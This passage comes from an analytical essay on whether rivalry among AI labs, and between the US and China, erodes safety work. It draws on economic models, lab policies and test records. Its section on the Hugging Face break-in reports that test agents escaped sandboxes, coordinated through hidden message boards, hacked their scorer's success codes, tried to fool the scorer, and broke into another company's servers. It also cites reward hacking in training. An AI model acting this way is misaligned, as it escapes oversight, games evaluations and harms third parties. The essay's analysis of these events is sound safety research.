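In an example where better technology makes production cheaper, these points are 0.511 and 0.588, so rivalry carries the technology at most 15% further. The chance of disaster is about 22.5% at the lower point and 25.5% at the upper one. The numbers are invented, but they show that racing need not be the main problem, because a firm that considers only its own profits may accept a very high risk of disaster even without a serious competitor.

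Rivalry matters much more if the firms can't see what each other is doing. When a firm is slow to learn that its rival has stopped, the rival falls behind while the danger continues. Both firms may then race until disaster is certain. The same happens if each is nearly sure that the other is a fanatic who will never stop. Better monitoring usually helps, but it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

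#### When slowing down pays

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than a firm's top speed. AI poses no danger while its capabilities stay within what that knowledge can handle, and the danger grows as the leading firm gets further beyond that limit. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

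The firms' behavior depends on the hazard, roughly the rate at which racing would bring disaster. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own progress, and β the rate at which they shrink with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh find two important levels of hazard, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. In one of their examples, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the levels are 0.5 and 1.

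When the hazard is below 0.5, the firms can't keep up a lasting truce from a level start. Competition isn't really the cause, because both firms would earn more by racing for ever than by pacing themselves together. They would have no reason to slow down even if they could sign a binding contract.

Between 0.5 and 1, the firms may race or pace themselves, and both would prefer to pace. A firm that slows down while its rival races regardless does worse, though sometimes only slightly. With a hazard of 0.9, for example, a leader gets a payoff of 0.3396 if it slows until its rival catches up and 0.3448 if it races at once.

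Above 1, racing regardless is no longer a stable outcome, because the danger is great enough that a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't.

Rivalry therefore keeps both firms in a race they would rather avoid, but only when the hazard is in the middle range. That range is (1 − g)β wide, so it disappears if a rival's progress doesn't reduce a firm's profits. For AI companies, β depends on how much they lose by being second. If customers leave a lab as soon as a competitor has a better model, β is large, and the labs could easily be stuck in a race that none of them wants.

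Secrecy makes pacing harder here too, because a lab that can develop a model unnoticed for some time can build up a lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, pacing works only if that time is short enough.

Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information because the teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't respond to what the others do. Knowing a rival's strength only helps such a team decide how much risk to take. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that sees its rival speed up can speed up too, and the prospect of that response discourages both from speeding up first. Frontier labs release models every few months and react to one another constantly, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is closer to their situation.

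#### Putting numbers on the contest between labs

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate what share of labs' speed comes from rivalry, though for an imagined scenario. Fudenberg and Koh don't estimate that share for the real labs. In Gan's scenario, three labs divide their computing power between research that makes AI more capable, safety research and serving customers. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. If they survive, one of them wins a commercial prize, and a lab that finishes a year before a rival has 2.5 times that rival's chance of winning it.

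Gan assumed that at full speed the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Both numbers come from an example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Gan then compared this race with a common rule that sets every lab's research effort at the same level, chosen to be best for the three labs as a group.

Two forces make the labs go faster than they would under the common rule. One is competition for the prize. The other is that each lab counts only its own third of the losses its speed might cause and ignores the damage to the other two labs. Economists call this an externality, and it would exist even without a prize. Gan removed each force separately.

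| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Each lab counts all the danger it adds, but still competes | About 37 months | 33% |
| A common rule for all three labs | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first eliminates 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. If Gan removes the externality first, the contest accounts for only 39%. The two forces strengthen each other, so there is no single correct share, but the average is 65%. The contest's average share is about the same for speed, where it accounts for 37 of the 51 extra months if removed first and about 32 if removed second.

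Many people will think a 75% chance of catastrophe is much too high. Gan also tried 25%, and the contest's share of the difference fell to 69% when the contest was removed first, 20% when it was removed second, and 44% on average. At the lower risk, labs that ignore the damage to others would go fairly fast even without a prize.

These percentages rest on an assumption rather than a measurement. Gan assumed that labs devote half their computing power to capability research, calculated how much of that effort impatience and the externality could explain, and set the importance of the prize high enough to explain the rest. If a real lab does that much capability research because its leaders don't believe in the danger, the model would wrongly attribute the effect of their disbelief to competition.

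The fit also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. Impatience and the externality alone would then make labs go as fast as Gan assumed, even without a contest. So people who think the danger is small can accept the paper's equations and still conclude that rivalry explains little of the labs' speed.

Some of the model's other results depend less on the exact share. The risk of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. Safety work is less effective during a race, because the labs use some of the extra safety to go faster. If each lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, racing labs would raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall only to about 54%. Under a common rule, the same safety effort would reduce the risk to 4%. For a similar reason, Gan expects the White House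 accord of September 2026, which concerns safety controls and audits, to leave the labs' speed unchanged.

Gan finds that openness could end the race if every lab published its discoveries immediately. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would speed up all the others, so each would have to consider the full danger. This is more of a thought experiment than a proposal, because real labs publish late and keep their best ideas secret, and foreign rivals would read the publications too.

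One lab can still reduce the risk by slowing down alone. If it cut its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals would cut theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. That is only about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve, but a lot for a single lab. But by Gan's formulas, the lab would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to about 1%.

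## Have AI companies cut safety work because of their rivals?

In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone makes everyone safer but almost certainly loses the race. OpenAI and Anthropic both made written promises that could have required them to slow down alone, and both have since changed those promises to allow for what rivals do. AI companies have also hurried some tests, published some safety documents late and broken up several safety teams. These actions support the claim that competition undermines safety only if the company actually did less to keep its AI safe and would have done more without rivals.

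### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. A model that reaches the "High" level needs strong safeguards before OpenAI releases it. If a model reaches the more dangerous "Critical" level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has worked out which safeguards would be enough.

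As an exception, if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that adjusting its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and announce the adjustment. It must also keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

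According to Fortune (2025), critics objected to a blunter sentence, "we may adjust our requirements", in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the blog post announcing the change. The post states the conditions in the next sentence.

OpenAI's stated reason is that its safeguards prevent less harm if anyone can already get help with a weapon from a rival's model, not that it would lose customers. That is true, though OpenAI would judge how much less. Two labs that both followed the clause couldn't undercut each other, because each would have to stay safer than the other. But a single reckless lab could still lead the rest to lower their safeguards to just above its own level. OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced any such adjustment so far, so the clause shows that it expected pressure from rivals, not that it gave in.

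Anthropic's change went further. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, set safety requirements for each level of AI ability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't meet them in time. In a letter that Mowshowitz reprinted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Senator Bernie Sanders quoted Anthropic's promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them got ahead of its safety procedures.

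Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans, which include a safety roadmap and regular risk reports with outside review. Anthropic kept an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors" in the version that took effect in July. Time reported that the promise to delay now applies only if Anthropic leads the race and considers the risk of catastrophe significant.

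Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time more directly that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. This is the clearest case of a lab weakening a safety commitment because of rivals. The condition about leading the race is exactly what we would expect if competition were the cause, although a company that had only become greedier would also prefer to blame its competitors.

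A weaker promise needn't mean less safety work, and the risk reports might be more useful than a pledge that Anthropic could have reinterpreted under pressure. But the early signs are mixed. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI speeding up AI research, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model, but METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk.

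### Hurried tests and late documents

The best evidence that competition shortened a safety test comes from the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives wanted to show the model before Google's annual developer conference, and that safety staff had nine days for their tests. An employee told the Washington Post, as quoted by techyes, that colleagues "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. Executives might have allowed only a short test because they didn't believe the model was dangerous, but that wouldn't explain why OpenAI presented it the day before Google's conference began.

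In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI, again in response to Google. According to Built In, Google's Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI's models on major benchmarks and was gaining users while ChatGPT lost them, and Altman told employees to drop everything and fix ChatGPT. Built In claims that OpenAI then rushed out GPT-5.2 despite known biases. Competition clearly caused the hurry, but it is less clear whether safety suffered, because a company can rush to improve a chatbot's speed and tone without changing its tests for weapons knowledge.

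In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days to check new models, down from months. The Decoder noted that OpenAI published its revised Preparedness Framework shortly afterwards. In it, OpenAI argued that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needed automated tests that could keep up.

An automated test can do in a day what once took people weeks. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. If automation alone explained the shorter testing times, the experts who look for unexpected dangers would still get as long as they used to. Labs could show whether they do by publishing how many days they give outside testers.

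AI companies have released some models before publishing the documents that describe their safety tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of tests and known limits, weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a similar document, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card the following month.

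These delays are weak evidence about competition. Writing up results takes little computing power, so a lab gains hardly any time on its rivals by publishing late. It is more likely that nobody senior insisted on publishing on time. It would be worse if the documents were late because the tests were unfinished, but outsiders usually can't tell whether they were.

### Staff, computing power and grades

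In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work on controlling superintelligence, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. That amount would have become a smaller share of the company's total as OpenAI bought more chips. People often remember the promise as more generous. *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, an article carried by Today Headline and written by a man who sued the company in 2025, described it as 20% of OpenAI's computational resources. Even with the more limited promise, Fortune reported in 2024, managers had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power.

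Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team. That October, it closed another team, which had studied how ready the world was for AGI. In February 2026, it broke up its mission alignment team and moved the members to other divisions, according to Çıtak (2026), *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*. OpenAI's head of systems safety, Johannes Heidecke, has also left, CTech reported.

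OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, may be the latest to have been disbanded. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded it in late July, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, as part of streamlining before selling shares to the public. OpenAI denies having disbanded the team.

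None of these accounts gives a rival as the reason. Leike complained about products, but a company without competitors also wants products to sell. The planned share sale suggests pressure from investors. Safety researchers may do more good inside the teams that build models than in a separate department, although they may find it harder to delay a product if they report to a product manager.

Spending would be better evidence than organisation charts, but no frontier lab seems to publish what share of its staff or computing power goes to safety. Without several years of those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the share fell as competition grew.

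The Future of Life Institute tries to compare AI companies in its AI Safety Index. Outside experts use public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire to grade them in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and plans for controlling superhuman AI. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, among them Meta and xAI, got a D or D−. No company got higher than a D for its plans to control superhuman AI.

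A grade based largely on documents favors companies that publish a lot, and it can't show why a company did badly. But all eight companies were competing with one another, and those with the best models also had the best grades, so rivalry doesn't push every company down to the same level. The leaders may be able to afford safety teams that the others can't.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious known failure of a lab's precautions happened during a safety test. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. To see the models' full abilities, staff had switched off some of the safeguards that customers' models have. They relied instead on sandboxes, isolated environments that are supposed to keep agents off the internet. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them reach a shared store of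 packages called Artifactory. The agents used it to communicate with each other and to get out of the sandboxes.

The trouble had begun two months earlier, in training. On 12 May an agent needed a file it couldn't reach, and left a note in Artifactory asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began to answer them. OpenAI had several chances to notice this.

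| Date | What the agents had done | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Used Artifactory as a message board and reached the internet through it | An internal team noticed both |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network for ways in | Staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Taken administrator control of Artifactory and overloaded it until it crashed | Staff took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and fixed the flaws they knew of |
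| 7 July | | Staff restarted the cybersecurity tests |

On 8 July the agents found a new way to leave messages, by writing them in folder names. One reacted with "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the next five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

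Most of the agents on the board were stuck. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% came from the 198, out of 898 in the test, that no model had ever solved. Some of those 198 were probably impossible. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes that prove success. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any code they had obtained by cheating, so they set out to fool the scorer.

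*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of METR's three investigators, describes how agents persuaded others to end their runs early, and probably fail, to find out how the scorer worked. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. The agents' research into the scorer led to the attack on Hugging Face, which they thought might hold clues. Between 10 and 13 July, they used passwords that people had left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production servers and copy four private code repositories.

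Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in, which it announced on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI did not realise that its own agents might be responsible until 20 July, after an alert about suspicious activity in its systems.

#### Was haste to blame?

METR's investigation can't settle this because OpenAI limited it mostly to what the agents did and why, excluded its own safeguards, and had the right to remove confidential information. The evidence on what went wrong at the company therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, which admits that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

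The decision to restart the tests on 7 July looks hasty. Two days earlier, staff had found that agents controlled a central piece of the research network. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't grasped the significance of the message board. A lab in less of a hurry might have kept the tests off until someone understood it.

OpenAI had also limited its monitoring, using other models to read agents' reasoning for signs of trouble mainly in the work it considered riskiest. It now estimates that its expanded monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. A lab short of chips, with rivals close behind, has an obvious reason to limit it. Hugging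 Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, was unimpressed, and called keeping track of agents' logs the "101 of agent monitoring".

Other facts are harder to explain by competition. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so it had no launch date to meet (OpenAI, 2026). The agents used previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. The decision on 27 June to let the test run looks like an on-call engineer's misjudgement, not a response to Google or Anthropic.

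Training had also rewarded the wrong behavior. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned full reward, which made similar cheating more likely later. A company with no rivals could make the same mistake, although it might have more time to check its exercises.

Anthropic and Meta reported escapes similar to OpenAI's from their own tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by models during its cybersecurity tests, 17 of which involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. Failures at several labs could result from the race between them or from a technical problem they share, so they don't help to show which is the cause.

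When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a challenge that every major lab had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, blamed competition, telling NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong* that it gives companies little incentive to impose safety controls on their own. If the case goes ahead, OpenAI's internal messages from the first week of July could show whether anyone mentioned a rival or a deadline.

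#### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI paused less of its model training than Altman's remark to reporters about a pause suggests. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn from rewards, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August, while smaller runs and work on products continued. OpenAI said securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, Altman said getting safety right mattered more than any company's momentum.

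The break-in wasn't the only reason. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). On 7 August, it had decided that Astra, an unreleased model that played no part in the attack, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, which should have triggered its promise to halt development. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts thought OpenAI should have stopped earlier, because the models that attacked Hugging Face might already have reached that level.

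Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads it. The company let some Astra training continue under its strictest security, and the framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. But "halt further development", taken at face value, implies more than that. Still, OpenAI held back its largest training run while Anthropic and Google were close behind, which is evidence against the strong version of the claim. The middle version is better supported, since OpenAI could have bought the extra monitoring before the break-in but did so only afterwards.

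### What labs hide from each other

Competition has a more direct effect on what outsiders can learn. In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on internal data that Anthropic had let it see. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers.

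That reason suits Anthropic commercially, but it is also a respectable safety argument. If Anthropic has found a way to make AI research go twice as fast, people who worry about a race shouldn't want every lab to copy it. Either way, the secrecy exists because Anthropic has rivals. The public loses evidence about the development that most alarms the people who signed "Pacing the Frontier". METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so readers can't safely rely on the company's account.

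OpenAI did something similar on a smaller scale. To protect its intellectual property, it allowed METR to print only thirty excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning about the Hugging Face attack, so METR had to paraphrase others. METR also admitted considering whether a harsh report would discourage labs from inviting investigators in future, though it stood by its conclusions. Both cases reduced openness but not testing, since METR's staff still saw the evidence. A lab with no competitors might not have invited them at all.

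### Can competition make AI safer?

Competition should at least improve the kinds of safety that customers notice. Anthropic argues more broadly that if a leading lab adopts good safety practices, others will copy them to avoid looking worse, a dynamic Amodei calls a "race to the top."

AI companies have sometimes influenced their rivals' safety work for the better. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI cited Anthropic's policy as a parallel for its new reports on models' abilities and safeguards, and said that Meta's framework had helped it decide which dangers to track. GovAI says the labs' voluntary frameworks also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Laws can constrain companies that don't follow their rivals' good example voluntarily.

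But labs can copy looser rules as easily as strict ones. OpenAI made its safeguards depend partly on what its rivals do in April 2025, and ten months later Anthropic made its promise to delay depend on its rivals too. There is no evidence that Anthropic copied OpenAI. Still, if companies consider each other's policies when writing their own, each one that loosens its policy makes it less embarrassing for the next to do so.

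In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published figures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* that can be used to test the argument about customers. Gray Swan put AI agents through 25 scenarios and counted how often they cheated.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
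| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The best models don't cheat much, as they would if competition forced every lab to neglect the problem. OpenAI has one of the strongest models on the market and the lowest rate of cheating, only months after its agents cheated their way into another company's servers. This supports the view that a lab can fix a fault that customers and newspapers have noticed without falling behind its rivals.

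The table gives less support to the idea that customers will force every company to improve. Companies still sell models that cheat in more than half of Gray Swan's runs. Google's two models differ nearly eight-fold in how often they cheat, and since the same company built both and faced the same rivals, the amount of competition can't explain the gap. Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to Google's line of fast, cheap models, whose buyers may care more about price. One set of results also can't show whether cheating would be rarer or more common with fewer labs.

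Cheating also harms customers, so competition should be good at removing it. The Hugging Face incident shows that a lab may treat risks differently when customers never see them. Afterwards, OpenAI ran the same sort of test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's users get, and found that its models' tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold. Part of the gap was deliberate, since the testers wanted to see what the models could do without restraints. But the result also means that OpenAI had ways to make its agents behave much better, and used more of them in its products than in its own laboratory.

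### Disbelief, cost and growth

Disbelief in the danger poorly explains how OpenAI and Anthropic behave as companies, because their leaders have warned of catastrophe for years. It better explains particular decisions. The people who let ExploitGym continue on 27 June knew that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into the network. They apparently didn't imagine what hundreds of cooperating agents would do with it, though more time might have helped them do so.

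Cost is harder to separate from competition. Monitoring that takes an extra 20% of computing power would be expensive even for a monopoly, but competition can make a lab treat an ordinary expense as unaffordable.

Rapid growth probably explains a good deal of what went wrong at OpenAI. ExploitGym alone launched tens of thousands of agents, many research jobs shared one set of credentials, and OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every exercise works as intended. Competition is one reason the company grows so fast, but investors and a billion eager users would push it to do so even without rivals.

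One way to isolate the effect of rivals is to compare how labs behave when they are ahead and when a rival is close behind. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, when no other company had anything as good. Fourteen months later, with a Google event about to begin, it allowed nine days to test GPT-4o. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. Axios noted that the model was still unreleased, and at that point Anthropic was able to hold it back.

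Those three cases fit the claim that close rivals make labs less careful. But GPT-4 and Mythos were also much bigger jumps in ability than GPT-4o, so a sensible lab would have given them more time with or without rivals.

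## Does rivalry between the United States and China leave room for safety?

If every American lab agreed to spend six more months testing each new model, Chinese labs could carry on as before. Many American politicians and executives conclude that their country can't afford to hold back. Their argument depends on four claims:

1. China is also racing to build superintelligence.
2. China is close enough behind to overtake the United States.
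3. Safety measures would cost the United States its lead.
4. Losing to China would be worse than the extra danger that comes from hurrying.

### The case for staying ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known version of the argument in June 2024, in *The free world must prevail*. He expected superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists, allowing a country to make a century of progress in military technology in less than ten years. He compared this to the Gulf War, when a coalition with weapons 20–30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost tens of thousands. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and might let the leading country destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy could use them.

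Aschenbrenner thought China's models were at best as good as those of second-tier American labs. But he expected the Chinese government to join the race once it saw what AI could do, to build power stations and data centres faster than Americans could, and to steal the algorithms it lacked. He argued that a dictator with superintelligence could then replace police and soldiers with robots that never rebel, and might stay in power for ever.

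He also wanted a lead for safety reasons. A country two years ahead could stop for six months at a dangerous moment, or move much of its computing power to alignment research. With a two-month lead, he wrote, there would be "no margin at all for safety". He thought hoping for a treaty was fanciful because each side could gain so much by breaking it.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a similar case. The company fears that if Chinese labs catch up, labs in both countries will release models without adequate testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate them. It thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening controls on chips and stopping Chinese labs from copying American models. Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competition, though its argument could still be right.

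Both Aschenbrenner and Anthropic accept that close competition undermines safety. Their remedy is a larger lead, which makes sense only if the leader is willing to give up some of that lead to be careful. Politicians who use this argument to oppose safety rules usually omit that condition.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Some Chinese companies want to build superintelligence. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, has said he believes in it, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described it as the ultimate goal.

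The Chinese government seems to have priorities other than reaching superintelligence first. Scott Alexander, in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), describes its strategy as "fast follow". Under this strategy, China accepts that its models will be a year or two behind American ones, spends about ten years catching up on chips, and tries to put AI into factories, robots and weapons before the United States does. A government that expected superintelligence within five years would be much more worried about being two years behind.

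China's behaviour over chips fits this account. When the United States let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, the Chinese government rejected the chips, apparently to protect its own chip industry. This would be a strange choice if China were trying to win a short race.

Rohit Krishnan, who writes the blog Strange Loop Canon, answered Alexander in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* (2025). He pointed out that the Chinese Communist Party has often moved huge sums of money quickly when it saw an opportunity, so its lack of interest in AGI might not last. He is right that American policy shouldn't depend on it lasting. But a country that might start racing is different from one that already is, especially if American policy affects whether it starts.

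Chinese officials have also warned about losing control of AI. A safety framework that a national standards committee published in September 2024 mentioned the risk that AI might copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that nobody can press the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work. Officials were still warning of threats to security and governance shortly before Xi Jinping's planned visit to Washington in September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Such warnings don't prove that China will slow down, since American lab leaders say similar things while going as fast as they can. Still, they would give China's leaders something to build on if they wanted an agreement.

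Chinese reactions to "AI 2027", a scenario in which a Chinese lab races an American one, provide a little more evidence. Within days of its publication in April 2025, a discussion of it on Zhihu, a large question-and-answer site, had more than 155,000 views. Many users resented China's role as the villain. Some dismissed the scenario as half science fiction or suspected that it was meant to influence American policy. One took it more seriously because of Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts. Another accepted that AI might advance quickly but questioned the scenario's assumptions about how hard alignment would be.

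Sina Finance and The Paper, two mainstream Chinese sites, published an article about the scenario with a timeline that left out China. A blogger reading the part where China "wakes up" to AGI joked that this had already happened, ahead of schedule. People in China could still open the original website without special software, even though it describes a coup against the Communist Party. If the government had regarded a race to AGI as a sensitive security matter, it might have blocked the site. But most Chinese posts about the scenario had few readers, so the censors may not have cared, and they may think differently now.

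In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) concluded that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They noted that neither country has anything like the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. Their conclusion about China seems to fit the evidence best. Chinese labs compete hard, and some want superintelligence, but there is little sign that the state has organised itself to build it first.

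### How far behind is it?

People's impressions of the gap between American and Chinese AI changed several times in 2026. In July the Beijing start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one popular test of web design. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had "reset the AI race overnight". Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index of model intelligence that month but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times. By late November the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the index, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, as Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported. Part of the change came from a new scoring method.

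China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the gap had fallen to a record low of about 3%. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* explains that the figure comes from a test called LiveBench, on which a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4. The same calculation gives a gap of 28% on Artificial Analysis' index in November. Such percentages depend mostly on the test. If a test is easy enough for every good model to score above 80, even a large difference in ability will look small.

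A more useful measure is how long ago American models were as good as China's are now. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated this using its index of general ability, and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has done so using its own tests. Estimates for cybersecurity alone include Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and the UK AI Security Institute's results, reported in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

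| Source | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability of Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK institute, in The Decoder | Open-weight models, cybersecurity | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 |
| Barry | Z.ai's GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Tom's Hardware | Open-weight models, late November 2026 | Up to 9 months |

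These estimates agree better than the headlines did. CAISI's figure deserves some suspicion, because a US agency might like to show that America is winning. CAISI also found that the gap was widening, whereas Artificial Analysis' index showed a fairly steady gap, as The Decoder pointed out in *China is falling behind in the AI race*. But CAISI's estimate of eight months is close to Epoch AI's average. Kimi K3 also made less difference than it seemed to in July. British and American government testers found it well below the best models at cyber tasks in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

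A lead of six to nine months leaves time for some extra testing, but not for a year's pause by the United States alone. All these estimates compare publicly available models, so they may miss a secret project on either side.

#### Chips

The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022. Alexander estimated that the United States had about ten times as much total computing power as China, and thought this gave it a lead of one to two years. He also cited projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of the computing power each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if the United States allowed large sales of good chips to China.

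Anthropic agrees that chips matter most. Testifying to the US Senate for the company, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. Anthropic cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

Opponents of the controls say that scarcity makes Chinese labs more inventive and speeds up China's own chip industry. Alexander had a good reply to the first claim. If a shortage of computing power made labs stronger, the United States could strengthen its own labs by burdening them with safety rules, and no opponent of the controls recommends that.

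Events in autumn 2026 gave both sides some support. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies from data centres elsewhere in Asia, and Z.ai reportedly had to delay new models. But DeepSeek was moving its software to Huawei's chips, as opponents of the controls would have expected. For now, the controls seem to be slowing China more than helping it.

#### Distillation

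On 8 September 2026, the FBI and two other US security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting abilities from American models through "industrial-scale" distillation. The Next Web reported that the agencies named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. American labs' terms of use forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers, but such training isn't in itself illegal.

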